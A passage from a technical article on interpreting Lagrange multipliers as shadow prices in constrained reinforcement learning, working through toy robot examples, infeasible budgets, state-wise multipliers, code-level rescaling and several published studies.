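The inequality puts no lower limit on λ*, so the multiplier can be small even when there is almost no slack. The three-speed robot's λ* is 4 at d = 1.5, d = 1.01 and d = 1.0001, although the slack is five thousand times smaller at d = 1.0001 than at d = 1.5. At d = 1.0001, if slow driving cost slightly more than measured, no policy could meet the budget.

In every finite CMDP with a single budget, the graph of V consists of finitely many straight pieces. The piece that starts at d_min therefore has a finite slope, and λ* equals that slope all the way down to d_min.

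The slope can also be very small. Suppose slow driving earned 7.9 instead of 2. The best policies would then mix slow and fast driving, and λ* would be (8 − 7.9)/(4 − 1), or about 0.03, for every budget between 1 and 4. λ* is small because the robot loses little reward by driving slowly, even when the budget is barely above the minimum.

At d = 1, the original robot's dual function is the largest of 8 − 3λ, 6 − λ and 2. It equals its minimum of 2 whenever λ ≥ 4, so every such λ is an optimal multiplier. Geometrically, this is because Ding and colleagues set V to −∞ where no policy is feasible. The graph therefore starts at d = 1, and a line through that end point can be arbitrarily steep without falling below the graph. A solver could correctly return 4 or 4,000.

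When the budget d is just above 1, λ* is 4. At d = 1, any number from 4 upwards is optimal, and below d = 1 the dual has no minimum, so λ* does not exist. As the budget shrinks, λ* therefore doesn't rise gradually in a way that could serve as a warning.

### When the price does rise near the edge

Other tasks do give a warning. Let an agent choose an action a between 0 and 1, with reward √a and cost a. Mixing actions doesn't help, because √a is concave, so the best policy for a budget d ≤ 1 is a = d. Then V(d) = √d and

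λ* = 1 / (2√d).

The minimum achievable cost is 0, so the slack is d. The multiplier is 5 at d = 0.01 and 50 at d = 0.0001. Since B = 1, the slack bound gives 0.2 and 0.02, which is correct but loose. Replacing B with V(d) − V(d_min) = √d tightens the bound to 2d, twice the true slack.

Hounie and colleagues describe this second kind of behaviour when they write that the sensitivity of the objective diverges as a constraint approaches the point of infeasibility. Their remark concerns an illustration with a single constraint and a differentiable perturbation function, and it holds for the √a agent. It doesn't hold for finite CMDPs, and differentiability alone doesn't ensure it either. The robot with reward −(x − 3)² and cost x has a smooth V and a minimum cost of 0, yet its λ* = 2(3 − d) only approaches 6 as d falls to 0. The multiplier diverges only if the first bit of cost above the minimum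 increases reward at an unlimited rate.

Hounie and colleagues also use sensitivity to measure how difficult a constraint is. That is reasonable if "difficult" means that tightening the constraint loses a lot of reward. But their illustration equates difficult constraints with nearly infeasible ones, and in a finite CMDP a constraint can be either one without the other.

In some realistic systems, the reward given up per unit of cost avoided does rise steeply near the minimum cost. *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning* (Liebeskind, Bhend et al., 2026) compared controllers for a simulated heat pump that must keep a house within temperature bounds while using little electricity. The cost is the time spent outside the bounds, weighted by how far outside, in kelvin-hours. For penalty weights between 0.05 and 0.4, avoiding one more kelvin-hour took 0.0004 to 0.003 kWh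 per square metre of floor. Moving from the largest weight tested, 2, to controllers meant to allow no violation took 0.07 to 0.39 kWh per square metre for each kelvin-hour avoided. These are differences between separately trained or tuned controllers, so they only approximate the slope of V, but the rise is about a hundredfold.

### Large prices that signal nothing

λ* scales with the rewards, so multiplying every reward in the three-speed robot's task by 100 raises λ* at d = 1.5 from 4 to 400, although the robot can still meet exactly the same budgets. The ratio B/λ* avoids this problem. It stays at 1.5 because B also grows a hundredfold.

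The multiplier can also be large because a single hazardous behavior earns a lot of reward. Suppose fast driving earned 800 instead of 8. For budgets from 1 to 4, the best policies would mix slow and fast driving, and λ* would be 798/3 = 266. At d = 3.9 the robot has nearly three units of slack, so its budget is easy to meet. Here B/λ* is 3, so the slack bound correctly gives no cause for concern.

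It helps to remove the units of cost as well. Let d_free be the lowest cost at which the agent earns its unconstrained best reward, which is 4 for the robot. The share of the useful range that the budget leaves open is (d − d_min)/(d_free − d_min). Dividing the slack bound by the same range shows that this share is at most

[B / (d_free − d_min)] / λ*,

the average price over the whole range divided by the price at d. With the original rewards the average price is 6/3 = 2, so λ* = 4 means that the budget lies in the lower half of the range. A multiplier of 40 would put it in the lowest twentieth. A designer can therefore ask how many times the average price λ* is, and that ratio does not depend on the units of reward or cost.

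### Training against an infeasible budget

Training algorithms don't solve the dual problem exactly. They repeat a dual update, which in its simplest form is

λ ← max(0, λ + η(Ĵ_C − d)),

where Ĵ_C is the measured cost of the current policy and η is a step size. If d is below d_min, the expected cost exceeds d at every update by at least d_min − d. After K updates the multiplier has therefore grown by about ηK(d_min − d) or more, and it keeps growing for as long as training lasts.

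For example, suppose the three-speed robot starts from λ = 0 with η = 0.1 and finds the best policy for the new penalty after each update. With an infeasible budget of 0.9, it drives fast for 4 updates and at medium speed for 26 more, which takes λ to 4.10. From then on it drives slowly, its cost stays at 1, and λ rises by 0.01 per update, reaching 13.8 after 1,000 updates in total. With a feasible budget of 1.1, λ reaches 4.04 after 36 updates and then hovers around 4.

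Early in training the two runs look almost the same. Later, the infeasible run's multiplier keeps climbing although its cost has stopped falling. The multiplier's final value of 13.8 depends on the step size η and the length of the run, so it is not a shadow price. Its rate of climb is more informative. Dividing the increase of 0.01 per update by η gives 0.1, which is the amount by which the budget falls short of d_min.

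Steady growth is necessary for infeasibility but does not prove it. Because the clipping at zero can only raise λ, adding up the updates gives

average of (Ĵ_C − d) over K updates ≤ (λ_K − λ_0) / (ηK).

*Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) proves a bound of this form for its own training rule. If the multiplier grows more slowly than in proportion to K, the long-run average cost meets the budget, so an infeasible budget rules out such slow growth. But the paper also constructs a one-step problem in which a flaw in the learner makes the multiplier grow without limit. The part of the network that predicts cost does not detect an unsafe action, so the policy has no direction in which to reduce the predicted cost and stays unsafe.

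*Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) used an impossible constraint to imitate a feasible behaviour that takes a long time to discover. An agent had to navigate an arena and, for the first 7.5 million steps, never touch the ground. A feasible constraint replaced this impossible one for the last 2.5 million steps. With ordinary multipliers, λ kept growing, the error of the network that estimates future rewards diverged, and performance collapsed. The imitation works because the dual update responds only to measured cost, so an impossible constraint has the same effect on λ as one the agent has yet to learn to satisfy.

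The paper's remedy is to normalise the weights on the reward and all the constraints so that they add up to 1, which kept training stable. A designer using this method has to calculate the shadow price λ by dividing the cost weight by the reward weight, so weights of 0.8 on cost and 0.2 on reward give λ = 4. If the budget is infeasible, the cost weight approaches 1, which looks harmless on a graph, but the ratio still grows without limit.

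If the budget is zero (d = 0) and costs are never negative, Ĵ_C − d can't be negative, so λ can rise but never fall. This happens even if some policy has zero cost, because any cost incurred during exploration raises λ permanently. The heat-pump study by Liebeskind and colleagues used a zero budget, which was also infeasible because an episode can start with the house outside its temperature bounds and the system has no cooling. In all ten of their runs with a learned multiplier, λ ended at 100 because that was the upper limit they had set.

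### Testing feasibility directly

A more direct test is to drop the reward and train the agent only to minimise cost. No policy has a cost below d_min, so the trained policy's cost is an upper bound on d_min. If that cost is below d, the trained policy meets the budget and the budget is therefore feasible, subject to error in measuring the cost.

If the trained policy's cost exceeds d, the result is less conclusive, because training may have missed a safer policy. In a finite CMDP with known transitions, the designer can settle the question by solving an ordinary single-objective problem to compute d_min exactly. In other cases, several runs with different algorithms and settings make the estimate of d_min more credible.

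The heat-pump results show why a separate run is worthwhile. When Liebeskind and colleagues trained SAC with a multiplier that rose to 100, it left an average of 7.5 kelvin-hours of violation in test episodes. SAC trained with a fixed weight of 100, and with settings tuned for that weight, left 3.8. The cost at the end of the first run would have overestimated the minimum by a factor of about two or more. The algorithms' internal cost estimates were no better as a guide. During training, the estimated excess violation was 15.5 to 20.1 for SAC and 1.8 to 5.3 for a second algorithm, DDPG, but SAC had the lower violation in the tests. The training and test episodes differed, so these numbers are not directly comparable, but a designer should still measure cost by running the policy.

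A minimum-cost policy may also be useless. A parked car never collides, so d_min = 0 in many driving tasks, and every positive budget is feasible. In *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026), no policy evaluated on a simulated race track completed the route, and lower cost largely reflected a shorter distance travelled. On the hardest setting of another driving simulator, the paper's method cut the share of episodes with very high cost from 31.6 to 19.4 per cent. But 28.6 per cent of its episodes had no cost and almost no return, compared with 5.2 per cent for the standard Lagrangian method, so part of the gain may have come from cars that did less.

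In such cases the designer probably wants to know the lowest cost at which the agent still does its job. One can find it by minimising J_C subject to a floor on J_R, which gives the smallest budget at which V reaches that floor. The three-speed robot needs a cost of 1.75 to earn a reward of 5, so a budget of 1.2 is feasible but too small for that reward. The navigation experiments in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* used a floor of this kind. With five behavioural constraints at once, the agent learned to satisfy them all but failed at the task. After the experimenters added a constraint that it reach its goal in 99 per cent of episodes, it learned to do the task while satisfying the other constraints.

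Several budgets need to be tested together, because they can be incompatible even if each can be met alone. Suppose the three-speed robot also has a delay cost of 4 per step when slow, 2 at medium speed and 1 when fast, and both budgets are 1.5. Slow driving meets the first budget and fast driving meets the second, but no mixture of speeds meets both. The right test is to minimise the largest excess over any budget. Here the minimum is 0.5, which the robot reaches by always driving at medium speed, so every policy exceeds at least one budget by 0.5 or more.

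An unconstrained run estimates d_free and the top of V, whereas the minimum-cost run estimates d_min. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* reports that earlier researchers used an unconstrained run to find a typical range of costs before choosing their budgets. Once the designer has done both runs, they know the slack directly and the bound B/λ* adds little. The bound is most useful when nobody has run the minimum-cost test and the range of rewards is known in advance.

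### A multiplier for every state

A budget on the average cost over all starting states can be met even if harm is unavoidable from some of them. A car that can brake at no more than 5 metres per second squared needs 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop from 20 metres per second. If it is travelling at that speed 30 metres from an obstacle, no policy can prevent a collision. *Feasible Actor-Critic* (Ma, Guan and colleagues, 2021) therefore applies the budget to each state separately, requiring the expected discounted cost from state s onwards, v_C(s), to be at most d wherever some policy can achieve this.

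Each state then needs its own multiplier λ(s), and since a continuous task has infinitely many states, a neural network estimates λ(s) from s. Training raises the network's output at s when the estimated v_C(s) exceeds d and lowers it otherwise. Ma and colleagues show that λ(s) tends to infinity if s is infeasible because, as with a single budget, the excess is positive under every policy, so every update raises the multiplier. They then use λ(s) to classify states. A multiplier of zero marks a state whose cost is strictly below d, a finite positive one marks a state on the boundary of the feasible region, and an "infinite" one marks an infeasible state.

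The proof shows only that infeasibility makes the multiplier diverge, but the map relies on the converse. In practice, the map needs a finite threshold above which a multiplier is treated as infinite. Ma and colleagues used 2, which they chose from the scale of the reward and cost estimates, and they call the relation approximate. Raw multipliers depend on the reward scale, so if all rewards were a hundred times larger, the multipliers at ordinary boundary states could exceed this threshold.

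In one demonstration, a simulated robot had to reach a button among moving blocks. The multiplier rose above 2 when a block was in the way, and the robot turned and waited. The multiplier dropped once the block had moved, and was zero when the robot had a clear path. This makes sense, but a few frames from single episodes don't show how often the multiplier map is wrong. The evidence that state-wise multipliers improve safety is stronger. In 100 test episodes of the button task, 3 exceeded the permitted rate of unsafe steps, compared with 52 to 73 for three methods that budget the average cost. In a driving task, 8 did, compared with 47 to 77 for the other methods. The safer policies also earned less reward.

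When v_C(s) exceeds d, the state may be infeasible or the policy may just be bad, and the cost estimate alone can't distinguish the two. Ma and colleagues argue that a large λ(s) points to infeasibility if the excess has persisted and the policy has had ample opportunity to improve. This inference depends on how fast the policy and the multiplier learn relative to each other. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of methods that compute which states can remain safe, describes a setup where the cost and reward estimates learn fastest, the policy more slowly and the multiplier network slowest of all. The network can then be thought of as following the overall trend of feasibility. If the policy is still improving quickly, a high λ(s) may only mean that it hasn't yet learned what to do at s.

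A neural network also spreads its errors. Changing its weights to raise λ at one state changes λ at similar states, so a hazard can make its safe surroundings look infeasible. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, identify this as a cause of the strong oscillations that such networks suffer in training, and they make two changes. Let F(s) be the discounted number of future violations from s, which should be zero. They add a penalty proportional to the square of the violation, with strength ρ, so that the policy responds to a violation at once, before the multiplier has caught up. And they compute a target for each state,

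max(0, λ(s) + ρF(s)),

and fit the network to these targets by regression, where the older method nudges its weights in the direction of the violation.

They tested the method on eight simulated tasks with five random seeds each, using a tolerance of 0.1 instead of zero. It had the best overall balance of reward and cost among the eight methods they compared. When they replaced the regression with the older gradient update, the oscillations grew. They also prove that the multipliers converge if the reward is concave and F is convex in the policy. These conditions are hard to verify, and they note that the occupancy-measure argument that makes an ordinary CMDP convex is difficult to extend to their setting. The proof also relies on an optimal multiplier function, and none exists if the agent can start in an infeasible state. In such a state, F(s) stays above zero and the target rises at every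 update.

Zhang and colleagues publish maps of λ(s) for a robot moving among obstacles at different speeds. As speed increases, the multipliers rise around the obstacles, because the robot needs more distance to brake, and fall inside them, because a fast robot leaves sooner. A robot inside an obstacle is already violating the constraint, so all these states are infeasible, and a map of feasibility would show them all as infinite. The multipliers vary inside the obstacles because λ(s) at the end of a finite training run is a sum of past violations, so it reflects how much violation occurred even where violation was unavoidable. The maps from the older method, used in *Feasible Actor-Critic*, showed nearly uniform high risk at high speed, which would have marked many safe states as infeasible.

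A state-wise multiplier can also be large when the constraint can be met. *BEE* (2026) trains robots that a person corrects during operation, and constrains the policy to stay close to the corrected actions. The multiplier is near zero in states where the policy is already close to the correction and large where the constraint is active. The person has demonstrated an acceptable action in those states, so a large value indicates a difference between the policy and the correction that further training can remove.

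The minimum-cost test can also be applied to individual states. The cost value v_C(s) of a policy trained only to reduce cost is an upper estimate of the lowest cost achievable from state s. If this estimate is below d, the state is feasible, whatever value the multiplier network gives it. If it is above d, the state may still be infeasible, and the difference estimates how much the budget would have to grow.

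## Do the multipliers that training produces equal the true price?

The multipliers that training produces match the true price only roughly, and sometimes not at all. The multiplier λ at the end of a training run is an estimate of the shadow price λ*. It can be wrong because the run stopped early or was still oscillating, because the policy network could not represent the best policy, or because a cap held λ down. The software may also express λ in units other than reward per unit of cost. In a small factory problem with a known price, a learned multiplier was 17 per cent too high. In a much larger set of robot simulations, the published multipliers were not in units of reward per cost, so they cannot be read as prices.

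### The dual update on the three-speed robot

Training alternates between improving the policy on the penalised reward and applying the dual update:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(Ĵ_C − d)).

The multiplier stops drifting only when the cost averages d.

Suppose the three-speed robot has a budget of 1.5 and a step size η of 0.3, and finds the best policy after every update. At λ = 0 it drives fast, which exceeds the budget by 2.5, so λ rises by 0.75 per update. After two updates λ is 1.5 and the robot switches to medium speed, which exceeds the budget by only 0.5, so λ now rises by 0.15 per update. Seventeen updates later λ reaches 4.05 and slow driving becomes best. Slow driving is 0.5 under the budget, so λ falls to 3.90, medium speed becomes best again, and λ returns to 4.05. This cycle repeats for the rest of the run.

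The two values lie on either side of the true price of 4 and differ by 0.5η, so a smaller step size brings both closer to it. Over the cycle, the robot's cost averages 1.5 and its reward averages 4, which equals V(1.5). But no single policy in the cycle achieves this. Always driving slowly earns only 2, and always driving at medium speed exceeds the budget. The software saves one of these two policies at the end, even though λ is close to the true price.

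Elenter, Chamon and Ribeiro (2024), in *Near-Optimal Solutions of Constrained Learning Problems*, describe the same behaviour in supervised learning. They trained a classifier with dual updates under several fairness constraints. After its accuracy had settled, it still violated at least one constraint in 85 per cent of the iterations they plotted. In convex problems, one can average the successive solutions. In non-convex problems, the guarantees usually require choosing at random among the solutions from the whole run, which means storing all of them.

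### Why an average of λ is a better estimate

A neural network takes time to adapt to a new penalty. Suppose the robot's policy is always the best one for the multiplier from ten updates earlier, with everything else as before. λ now climbs from zero to 9.6 before the robot slows down enough for λ to fall. It then settles into a 42-update cycle between 2.40 and 5.55. A designer who reads off the last value could report any price in that range. The average over a full cycle is 3.975.

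Averaging the multipliers works because the dual function g is convex, so its value at the average multiplier is no higher than the average of its values at the individual multipliers. The designer should leave out the initial overshoot and average over several complete swings. The size of the swings is also worth reporting, because it shows how far off a single reading could be.

A smaller step size also helps. With η = 0.03, the swing shrinks to about 0.3, but λ needs roughly ten times as many updates to get there. Convergence proofs rely on slow multiplier updates. According to Spoor and colleagues, Borkar showed in 2005 that the multiplier converges to λ* if it changes slowly enough for the policy to adapt to it.

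Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel proposed a different remedy in 2020, which treats the multiplier as a controller of the kind that engineers use for thermostats and motors. Writing e for the latest excess cost Ĵ_C − d, their PID update is

λ = max(0, K_P e + K_I I + K_D D).

I is the running sum of past excesses, kept at zero or above, and D is the latest rise in cost, or zero if the cost fell. The gains K_P, K_I and K_D set how strongly λ reacts to each term. With K_P = K_D = 0, the rule reduces to the ordinary dual update with η = K_I. The other two terms raise λ as soon as the cost is too high or rising, before the sum has grown, which damps the swings.

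The damping terms are not part of the price. Both are zero once the cost has settled at d, so λ equals K_I I, but until then λ also includes the controller's reaction to the latest measurement. The FSRL library for safe reinforcement learning sets K_P to 0.05 and K_I to 0.0005 by default. With these values, a cost 10 units over the budget immediately adds 0.5 to λ through K_P, while K_I I takes 100 updates at the same excess to grow by as much. A designer who uses a PID rule should wait until the cost is steady before reading λ.

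### Runs that look finished

A multiplier can also be wrong without oscillation. Suppose the robot has a budget of 1.99, just below the cost of medium speed, with η = 0.3 and an immediate response to each new λ. After two updates, λ reaches 1.2 and the robot switches to medium speed. Its cost is then 0.01 over the budget, so λ rises by 0.003 per update and takes more than 900 further updates to reach 4.

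If the run stops after 300 updates, λ is about 2.1, roughly half the true price. The training curves would not show this error, because the reward is constant, the cost is half a per cent over the budget, and λ looks almost flat. The error arises because the dual function falls by only 0.03 between λ = 1 and λ = 4, so every multiplier in that range is nearly optimal. The dual function is similarly flat whenever the budget lies close to a kink in V.

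The starting value and the step size matter more in short runs, and the OmniSafe documentation warns that the method is sensitive to both. If either is too large, the agent may earn little reward, and if they are too small, it may exceed the budget. A simple check is to start one run with λ well below the expected price and another with λ well above it. If the two runs end at different multipliers, the dual update has not converged or the price is not unique.

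### What a limited policy class does to the price

A network of fixed size can represent only some policies, so training estimates the slope of the best reward that this network can earn at each budget. That slope may differ from the slope of V.

Suppose the robot's network always gives each speed a probability of at least 10 per cent. This restricted robot's minimum cost is 1.4 instead of 1, because even at its most cautious it drives fast in a tenth of its steps. Many real policies have a similar limitation. For example, Wang, Tao and Liu (2026), in *Power-Budgeted Underwater Vehicle Control via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, train policies that add random variation to each thruster command, and the amount is the same in every state.

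| Budget d | V(d), any policy | λ*, any policy | Best reward, restricted | λ*, restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 2.8 | 4 | infeasible | none |
| 1.5 | 4 | 4 | 3.4 | 4 |
| 2.05 | 6.05 | 1 | 5.6 | 4 |
| 3 | 7 | 1 | 6.7 | 1 |

At d = 1.5 and d = 3, the restricted robot earns less reward, but its multiplier equals the true price. At d = 2.05, its multiplier is four times the true price, because the random fast driving uses up budget and moves the kink from a cost of 2 to a cost of 2.1. At d = 1.2, the budget is feasible in principle, but the restricted robot cannot meet it, so its multiplier would grow without limit.

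Published bounds limit how large such errors can be. Elenter and colleagues measure the richness of a network by a number ν, chosen so that every function in the ideal class lies within ν of some function the network can represent. If the losses change by at most M per unit of distance between functions, then for a single constraint the duality gap is at most

Mν(1 + λ̃),

where λ̃ is the multiplier of a slightly altered dual problem. A larger network has a smaller ν, and the gap shrinks in proportion.

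Their assumptions also limit the error in the multiplier itself. At the network's multiplier λ_net, the ideal dual function is within Mν(1 + λ_net) of its best value. If that function has a curvature of at least μ, being close to the best value means being close to the best point, so

(λ_net − λ*)² ≤ 2Mν(1 + λ_net) / μ.

The error in the price therefore shrinks only with the square root of ν, and it can be large if the dual function is nearly flat. Elenter and colleagues prove their results for supervised learning with strongly convex losses. A finite CMDP doesn't meet these conditions because its dual function is piecewise linear, with no curvature between the kinks. The bounds are best read as an explanation of why richer networks give better prices, and they don't give an error bar for a particular robot.

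The restricted price is more useful when a designer plans to loosen the budget and retrain the same network, because the gain will follow that network's own curve. It misleads only if the designer takes it as a fact about the task, for example when deciding whether any controller could do better with a larger budget.

### Multipliers at a cap

Many programs put an upper limit on λ so that a long run of violations cannot drive it to an extreme value. After each update, OmniSafe clips λ to between zero and an upper bound, if the user has set one. Wang and colleagues also set a lower bound above zero.

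With a cap of 3 on λ and a budget of 1.5, the three-speed robot's multiplier climbs to 3 and stays there. The robot drives at medium speed, which has a cost of 2, so the updates would keep raising λ if the cap allowed it. The true price at this budget is 4. If a policy is the best one for λ = 3 and still exceeds the budget, we can conclude only that the true price is above 3 or that the budget is infeasible. In the heat-pump runs where λ ended at its limit of 100, the budget was infeasible.

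The capped value is still a correct price for a different budget, one equal to the cost the agent ended up with. At a cost of 2, the optimal multipliers run from 1 to 4, so the robot's multiplier of 3 is one of them. The same holds for any fixed penalty. A lower bound above zero can instead make the multiplier too high. If an underwater vehicle already uses less power than its budget allows, the true price is zero, but λ stays at its smallest permitted value.

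Software can warn about this automatically. *Update of multipliers and penalties*, in the documentation of the optimal control program GRAMPC, describes a multiplier reaching its bound as a sign of an ill-posed or even infeasible problem. The program sets a status flag when this happens. A training log for a safe reinforcement learning agent could easily include the same flag.

### Rescaling inside the code

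A multiplier can converge perfectly and still not be in units of reward per unit of cost. PPO-Lagrangian, the version of PPO with a learned multiplier, trains on advantages. The advantage of an action is how much better it does than the policy's average behaviour in the same state. There is one advantage for reward, A_R, and one for cost, A_C. In OmniSafe's version the policy is trained to increase

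(A_R − λA_C) / (1 + λ).

Dividing by 1 + λ shrinks both terms by the same factor, so it changes only the size of the policy's updates, not the units or the balance between reward and cost. This stops a large λ from producing very large updates.

Standardising the advantages does change the units. OmniSafe's data buffer has an option that subtracts the mean from the reward advantages and divides them by their standard deviation σ_R. The matching option for cost only subtracts the mean. With both options on, the policy trains on

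A_R/σ_R − λA_C = (1/σ_R)(A_R − λσ_R A_C),

so the price in reward per unit of cost is λσ_R, and the λ in the training log has to be multiplied by σ_R.

For the robot at d = 1.5, the best policy splits its steps equally between slow and medium driving. The reward advantages are −2 and +2, so σ_R = 2, and the logged multiplier settles at 2 although the price is 4. At d = 1.9, the robot drives at medium speed in 90 per cent of its steps. The price is still 4, but σ_R falls to 1.2, so the logged multiplier is 3.33. The logged multiplier therefore rises as the budget grows, which the true price cannot do.

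Discounting can also distort the multiplier. OmniSafe compares the budget with the total cost of an episode, but PPO normally uses discounted advantages. Suppose an action incurs a cost of 1 now and yields a reward of 1 a hundred steps later. In episode totals, it yields 1 unit of reward per unit of cost. With γ = 0.99, the discounted reward is only 0.37, so the policy stops taking this action once λ exceeds 0.37. The effect is small if reward and cost arrive at about the same time.

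Wang and colleagues maximise a discounted sum of reward while limiting average thruster power in watts, a budget with a clearer physical meaning than a hand-tuned penalty. The shadow price for the problem as they write it would be in discounted return per watt. However, their policy update weighs reward advantages against power advantages. If both use the same discount, the multiplier is closer to reward per step per watt, and with γ = 0.99 it differs from the shadow price by a factor of about 100.

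In some methods the multiplier measures something other than reward. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, 2026) adjusts λ while a trained agent works on a new task. The agent's network stays fixed, and a larger λ makes actions with a high predicted cost less likely. The adjusted policy minimises its divergence from the original policy plus λ times the predicted cost. The multiplier is therefore a price in divergence, and it does not directly estimate the reward that a larger budget would bring. The update also divides the excess cost by the largest budget in the environment's range, which only changes the effective step size.

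The choice of optimiser for λ affects the path λ takes during training but not its units. OmniSafe lets the user choose the optimiser. Adam, a common choice, divides each step by the recent size of the gradient, so a steady excess of 0.1 over the budget raises λ at nearly the same rate as a steady excess of 10. The growth of λ then no longer shows how far the agent is over its budget.

### Eight tasks and 25 fixed multipliers

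Spoor and colleagues published the largest comparison of multipliers with the rewards and costs they lead to. Their March 2026 revision covers eight tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of simulations. In four tasks a small robot navigates among hazards, and in the other four a body with legs runs as fast as it can under a speed limit. The sweep mentioned earlier used 25 fixed multipliers, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale. They also trained PPO at two cost limits with the ordinary dual update, with a PID rule, and with the fixed multiplier that the sweep indicated for that limit. They used 10 random seeds for each setting, for a total of 2,480 runs of 35 million steps each.

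For each task they plotted return against cost to estimate V, and took the slope as the sensitivity of return to the cost limit. The slope differs between tasks and can change within a task. In PointCircle1, where the robot circles inside a bounded area, return rises steeply up to a cost of about 20 and then flattens. In PointButton1, where it must reach the right button, the slope is nearly constant. They conclude that one can tell little about how restrictive a cost limit is from its value without also knowing the slope at that point. They add that a steep slope does not mean that a task is harder to learn.

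The curve for Hopper, a one-legged runner, is steep up to a cost of about 25, flatter up to about 300, and then steep again. The true V is concave, so it cannot become steeper again, and exact solutions for a series of fixed multipliers would also lie on a concave curve. The last steep part must therefore come from imperfect training or from the smoothing of the curves. An estimated price also depends on the training algorithm as well as the task. In a smaller test on PointCircle1, the curve for SAC had a different shape from the curve for PPO, and PPO achieved the better trade-off between return and cost.

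In the study's first version, multipliers learned with the ordinary dual update also matched the best fixed multiplier from a sweep in two navigation tasks and earned more reward than it in the other two. The study's explanation is that training goes very differently when λ changes along the way. If λ alone determined the result, as it does in theory for an exactly solved problem, a changing multiplier could not do better than the best fixed one at the same cost.

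The runs at two cost limits allow a direct estimate of the price. With the ordinary dual update, going from a limit of 10 to a limit of 25 raised the return in PointGoal1, where the robot drives to a series of goals, by about 1 per unit of cost. In PointCircle1 the gain was about 0. The fixed multipliers that the sweep indicated for the same limits were quite different:

| Task | Multiplier at limit 10 | Multiplier at limit 25 | Measured gain per unit of cost |
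|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 4.67 | 2.31 | about 1 |
| PointCircle1 | 1.07 | 0.80 | about 0 |

The gain per unit does not lie between the two values in each row, as it would if these multipliers were prices. In PointGoal1, the multipliers would imply a gain of at least 2.31 × 15, or about 35 points of return, which is more than the average return at any of the 25 settings in that task.

The supplement explains most of this. All the runs scale the cost gradient so that reward and cost pull equally hard on the policy at λ = 1. The policy moves in the direction

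(∇J_R − λβ∇J_C) / (1 + λ), where β = ‖∇J_R‖ / ‖∇J_C‖.

The weight on cost in reward units is therefore λβ, but the paper reports λ and not β. At an exact optimum where the budget binds, ∇J_R equals λ* times ∇J_C, so β equals the price λ* and the update is zero only if λ = 1. With exact gradients, the stored multiplier λ would end at 1 for every task and every binding budget, and only β would indicate the price.

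The multipliers in the supplement range from 0.07 to 7.95, probably because the gradients are noisy estimates and the runs stop before an exact optimum. In the running tasks, where returns are in the thousands, the multipliers are between 0.07 and 1.7, no larger than in the navigation tasks. The scaling lets the same settings work across tasks with different rewards, as intended, but it also removes the reward scale needed to interpret a multiplier as a price.

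These multipliers do agree with theory in one respect, since in all eight tasks the multiplier is lower at the looser limit. But this is weak evidence that they behave like prices, because each one was found by looking up where the cost curve crosses the limit. Cost falls as λ rises, so a looser limit gives a smaller λ almost automatically.

Even a multiplier taken from the sweep may not reproduce the cost it was chosen for. On PointCircle1, the fixed multiplier for a limit of 25 led to an average cost of 4.75, although the return was close to the curve's value at that cost. One possible reason is that, as described earlier, policies with quite different costs can be equally good under a penalty fixed at λ*.

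### A factory with a carbon budget

A better test needs a task small enough to solve exactly. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) has such a task, in which a simulated factory holds between 0 and 8 units of stock and demand switches at random between a low and a high level. Each day the factory makes up to three units, using either dirty or clean energy. A unit sells for 10. Making one with dirty energy costs 2 and emits 3 tons of carbon dioxide. Making one with clean energy costs 5 and emits 0.5 tons. Unsold stock costs 1 per unit. Profits and emissions are discounted with γ = 0.95, and the budget is 31.35 tons, 30 per cent of what the factory would emit without a limit.

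With 18 states and 8 actions, the problem is small enough to solve exactly as a linear program, and the shadow price is 1.20 in profit per ton. A hand calculation gives the same number. Switching one unit from dirty to clean energy costs 3 more and avoids 2.5 tons, or 3/2.5 = 1.20 per ton avoided.

Rawat then trained agents on the factory problem with Q-learning, a method that learns the value of every action in every state from experience, and adjusted λ with the ordinary dual update. The table gives the learned agents' results averaged over ten random seeds.

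| Method | Profit | Emissions | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact solution | 186.4 | 31.35 | 1.20 |
| Q-learning without a budget | 257.8 | 99.08 | none |
| Q-learning with a learned multiplier | 178.4 | 28.44 | 1.40 |

In every seed, the multiplier rose from zero and settled near 1.40 with hardly any overshoot, so averaging over more seeds would not remove the 17 per cent error. At a price of 1.40, the factory's owner would value permits for ten more tons at 14, when they are worth 12.

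At λ = 1.40, a unit made with dirty energy costs 2 + 3 × 1.40 = 6.20 including the penalty, and one made with clean energy costs 5.70, so an exact optimiser would use only clean energy. Without a limit, the factory makes about 35 discounted units, all dirty, so on clean energy alone it would emit at most about 17 tons. The trained agent emitted 28, so it was still using dirty energy in some states. Its learned values probably lagged behind the penalty, so λ rose above the true price before the agent changed its behaviour. Since the final policy emits less than the budget allows, more updates would probably have brought λ down.

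The exact optimum also chooses at random between dirty and clean energy in one state, but Q-learning picks a single best action in each state. This limitation and the excess in λ both push profit below 186.4. Part of the gap arises because Rawat stopped each test run after 100 days, which lowers the measured profit by one or two per cent.

Comparing the two trained agents gives a better estimate of the price than the multiplier does. The agent trained without the budget earned 257.8 − 178.4 = 79.4 more and emitted 99.08 − 28.44 = 70.64 tons more, which is 1.12 per ton. This is an average over a very large change in the budget, but it is a good estimate here because V is almost linear over the whole range. The same calculation with the exact solutions gives 1.18.

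### Training at two nearby budgets

The same comparison works for any task and requires no access to the code's internal scaling. You train the agent with a budget d₁ and again with a slightly larger budget d₂, using several seeds each time, and measure the average reward and cost of the final policies. You then divide the difference in reward by the difference in measured cost, not the difference in budget, because trained agents often miss their budgets. If the multipliers from the two runs are true prices, this ratio lies between them, because V is concave. For the three-speed robot, budgets of 1.5 and 1.6 give rewards of 4 and 4.4, and the ratio of 4 equals both multipliers. Budgets of 1.9 and 2.3, which lie on either side of a kink, give rewards of 5.6 and 6.3, and the ratio of 1.75 lies between the multipliers of 4 and 1.

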